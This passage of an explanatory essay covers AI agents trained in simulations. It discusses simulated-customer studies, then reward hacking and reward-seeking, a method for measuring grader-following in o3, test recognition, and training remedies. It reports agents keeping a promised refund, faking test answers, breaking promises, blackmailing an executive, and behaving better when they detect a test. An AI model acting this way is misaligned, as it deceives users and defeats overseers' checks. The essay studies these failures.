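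GPT-4o had the lowest error of the main models, at 0.096, or about 10 percentage points. The newer GPT-5.1's was 0.172, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a more realistic customer. Different groups of people also differed from each other by 0.081, partly because the measure ignores the sign of each difference, so random differences never cancel out. For predicting whether the agent would succeed, the best simulated customers were therefore almost as good as another group of people, even though they talked quite differently from people.

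*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions. The researchers chose 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. In five runs with a simulated customer, a GPT-4o agent had completed each task between zero and five times. The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers, with about 40 people in most of the nine groups they compared.

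With American customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points below the 50% that the choice of tasks implies for simulated customers. But the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on those it had completed in three runs out of five. Some of the gap between 0% and 30.8% is probably luck in how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so a few such tasks could easily have ended up in the hardest group.

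The calibration error also varied with the customer's dialect. It was 11.7 points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. A developer who relied on simulated customers would probably not notice that the agent served the second group worse.

In both studies, the "real" customers were participants following a script, with none of their own money at stake. That allows a controlled comparison with simulated customers, but it leaves out most of what went wrong for Claudius, such as customers trying to get a free PlayStation.

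### Whether people are too hard to simulate

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, uses the sim-to-real gap to explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than other professions. Lee argues that AI developers can train a model to superhuman performance when they can reproduce the task in a training environment. They can do this for Go, code and formal proofs. They can also do it for a walking robot, because the floor doesn't react to what the robot does, but much less well for a robot using a hammer.

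Lee thinks most office work is hard to simulate, even though it happens on computers, because nearly every profession involves other people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Without simulations, AI companies would need to collect data from people doing the work, or deploy agents that aren't yet good at it and let them learn from their mistakes. Both are slow and expensive, so Lee doesn't expect mass disruption of other professions in 2027 or 2028.

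Claudius's customers responded to whatever it did, and when one trick stopped working, they tried another, as the researchers who attacked KataGo did. A developer could easily give Vending-Bench customers who beg for discounts, but would find it much harder to think of the onion contract in advance.

However, the studies of τ-bench suggest that Lee overstates how hard it is to simulate people in routine work. An agent that changes a flight booking mostly needs to know what the customer wants, and the best simulated customers predicted its success fairly well. Simulators designed for the purpose may do better. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a small model trained to imitate users, whose calibration error on τ-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. Agents trained with it also got better at dealing with simulated users they hadn't met before. But those users were also language models,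 and if they are all too polite in the same way, an agent could improve with every one of them and still do badly with an angry person.

Scoring the agent would still be a problem even if the simulated customers were realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's pass-or-fail score was only weakly related to how people rated the service. Language models asked to rate it instead were too generous, and GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall score by 18% of the scale. An agent trained on either score might learn to update the database correctly while annoying the customers.

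The improvement in Anthropic's shop is evidence against another part of Lee's argument, that agents will get better only slowly at work that developers can't simulate. Within months Claudius went from losing money to mostly profitable weeks, without any special training as a shopkeeper. Newer general-purpose models, better tools and a compulsory checklist were enough for it to serve customers who dealt with it in good faith, but people still had to rescue it from customers who set out to exploit it.

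Driving also depends on how other people behave, and Waymo needed real miles as well as simulated ones, at first with a person at the wheel to prevent accidents. An AI shopkeeper can learn from real customers more cheaply, since its worst mistakes in an office have cost at most a few thousand dollars. A lawyer's or a doctor's mistakes can do far more harm, so AIs doing that work would need close supervision while they learned from real clients and patients.

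## What agents learn about the training environment itself

In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, which raised its bank balance and so its score. A reliable agent does what its user meant, but practice rewards whatever the scorer measures. The scorer is part of the simulator, so learning to raise the score against the user's interests is a form of model exploitation. More realistic physics or web pages won't prevent this, because even an exact copy of the environment can have a bad scorer.

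### Findings made for the judge

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings looked. They then planted a hidden behaviour in each model under investigation and graded the auditor pass or fail. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

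Training worked once a judge compared two investigations of the same model and some of the models had nothing to find. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. These results come from automated scoring too, though the auditor also did well on a separate set of harder cases.

Such behaviour is common. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes that models often learned to exploit without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists habits of current models, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program and playing down problems with their work.

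An agent may learn only a narrow trick, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped. Researchers call this reward hacking. It could also learn the more general strategy of working out what will score well and doing that. This is called reward-seeking, and it is harder to detect because it usually produces good work.

### Why training may not reveal it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its developers could have discovered this by moving the coin.

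Moving the coin works because the reward moves with it, so an agent that still runs to the right scores badly. No similar change can catch an agent that pursues the score itself, because developers also have to score each new situation they add, and an agent that correctly predicts the score will do well. During training, such an agent can behave exactly like one that cares about the user's intentions.

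The two behave differently once the scorer is wrong or absent. A coding agent that wants to pass the tests may leave a fault that no test covers. If nobody is checking, a reward-seeker's training gives little indication of what it will do. After deployment, users often rely on work without checking it because checking would take too long.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and observed whether its behaviour changed too. A grader is the automated process that scores a model in training. They changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preferences as fact. If they had put this information in the prompt instead, the model might have disbelieved it or suspected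 a test.

In preliminary tests, they instilled the preference of only one party. This didn't work well, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too. They therefore taught each model that two parties wanted opposite things, then taught a second copy the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies' log-odds of using a given coding style:

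$$\Delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Here $a$ is the share of programs written in that style by the copy that believes the grader wants that style and the other party wants the alternative, and $b$ is the same share for the copy that believes the reverse. A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted capability and included no safety training. They used three matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. They trained 36 separate copies of each version.

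The later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When two of those three parties conflicted, the results changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on two other sets that Højmark and colleagues examined closely.

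They then tried the method on honesty. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep its word or use the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

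| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version had already broken promises about as often before it read the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

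### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but it failed for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader. That's plausible, but they haven't shown that the method can reliably recognise a model that puts users first.

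Sensitivity to beliefs about the grader distinguished models that cheat from models that don't. On one style choice, these beliefs shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a copy trained to exploit tests by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were only 2 and 15 points.

The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't describe the model OpenAI released. The honesty test also resembled the situations in the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party, although this alone wouldn't explain why the effect grew during training.

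*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo may have had too little of that training for reward-seeking to develop, or the effect may be specific to some models and training methods. It would take more training runs to tell which.

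### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a theory of how such traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

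A much simpler model than theirs shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent uses some strategy in a share $p$ of its attempts, and earns $r_1$ on average with it and $r_0$ without it. If training follows the slope of the expected reward, each step changes the log-odds $\theta$ of using the strategy by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,p(1-p)(r_1-r_0)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny for a rare strategy, because training can't reinforce what the agent hardly ever does. With equal payoffs, a strategy that the agent uses in 10% of attempts at first will reach 50% about 76 times sooner than one that starts at 0.1%.

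Now suppose the common strategy is a trick that works in only one environment, with a different trick for each environment, and the rare strategy is to work out what the grader rewards. If there are $N$ environments, each trick gets only $1/N$ of the training, while reasoning about the grader is rewarded in all of it. With more than 76 environments, reasoning about the grader becomes the usual strategy before any of the tricks do, despite starting out 100 times rarer. If it started out 1,000 times rarer, that would take about 750 environments.

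*Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in another toy model. Reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. Neither calculation shows how common reward-seeking is in a real model before training. The experiment on o3 doesn't show whether varied training favours reward-seeking, because it compared earlier and later stages of one run rather than narrow and varied training of the same length.

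The prediction is awkward because variety is also the main remedy for the sim-to-real gap. Developers vary the training environment so that agents can't rely on tricks that work in only one setting. Domain randomisation stopped OpenAI's robot hand from relying on one exact value for friction, and the drone that failed in the L-shaped corridor was the one that had trained in a single layout.

The conflict hardly arises for the hand and the drone, because a small network that maps sensor readings to motor commands has no concept of a grader. A language model's training text includes a great deal about graders and benchmarks, so it can draw on that concept from the start. The agents most at risk are therefore those that practise in thousands of simulated offices, websites and terminals, which are also the agents that most need variety.

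Varied training environments also favour good general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully or asking what the user is trying to achieve. When the scorer is accurate, these strategies score as well as reward-seeking does. Each faulty scorer gives reward-seeking an advantage, so a developer would probably do better to repair or remove faulty scorers than to cut the number of environments. Doing so removes the advantage but doesn't penalise reward-seeking that has already developed.

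### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that takes graders into account has a reason to work out whether one is present. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Some used the affair to blackmail the executive. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

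What a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour. Anthropic also didn't assign the two beliefs at random, so a run that was already heading towards blackmail might have been more likely to treat the story as real. Even so, a difference this large makes it hard to trust good behaviour in an obvious test.

An agent's ability to recognise tests also undermines the rule of three, which assumes that trials resemble later use. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 attempts when it believes it is being tested and once in 50 otherwise. If it recognises every test, it has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, but will then fail in 2% of real uses. If it mistakes 5% of the trials for real work, its chance of a clean record falls to about 4%. Testers therefore need only some of the trials to be convincing.

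Newer evidence suggests that asking a model what it has noticed, or reading its reasoning, won't always reveal it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in, and the difference grew during training. When researchers manipulated its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

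Models can also recognise tests for reward-seeking. In an example Højmark and colleagues picked out, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. Its answer looked right but doesn't show what the model would do in ordinary work.

### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also try to teach an agent good behaviour that carries over to situations it hasn't practised. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of doing this on older Claude models. Training the models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. The models may have mainly learned how to behave in that kind of test.

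Training on quite different material carried over further. In one experiment, after the model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test that put the model itself in the difficult position. Documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. So teaching an agent why promises matter may do more to make it keep them than drilling it on the promise task.

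OpenAI has found something similar with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that this broadly improved results on other tests of alignment. They reproduced the main results on one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, with about 51,000 practice attempts, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their invented training situations weren't good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

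Both lines of work measure success with further tests. A model would improve on these whether it had become more reliable or had only got better at recognising what graders like, so a misbehaviour rate near zero doesn't show which happened. Højmark and colleagues' method could help because it doesn't depend on a high score. A developer could teach two copies of the trained model opposite things about what the grader rewards, then check whether both still keep their promises.
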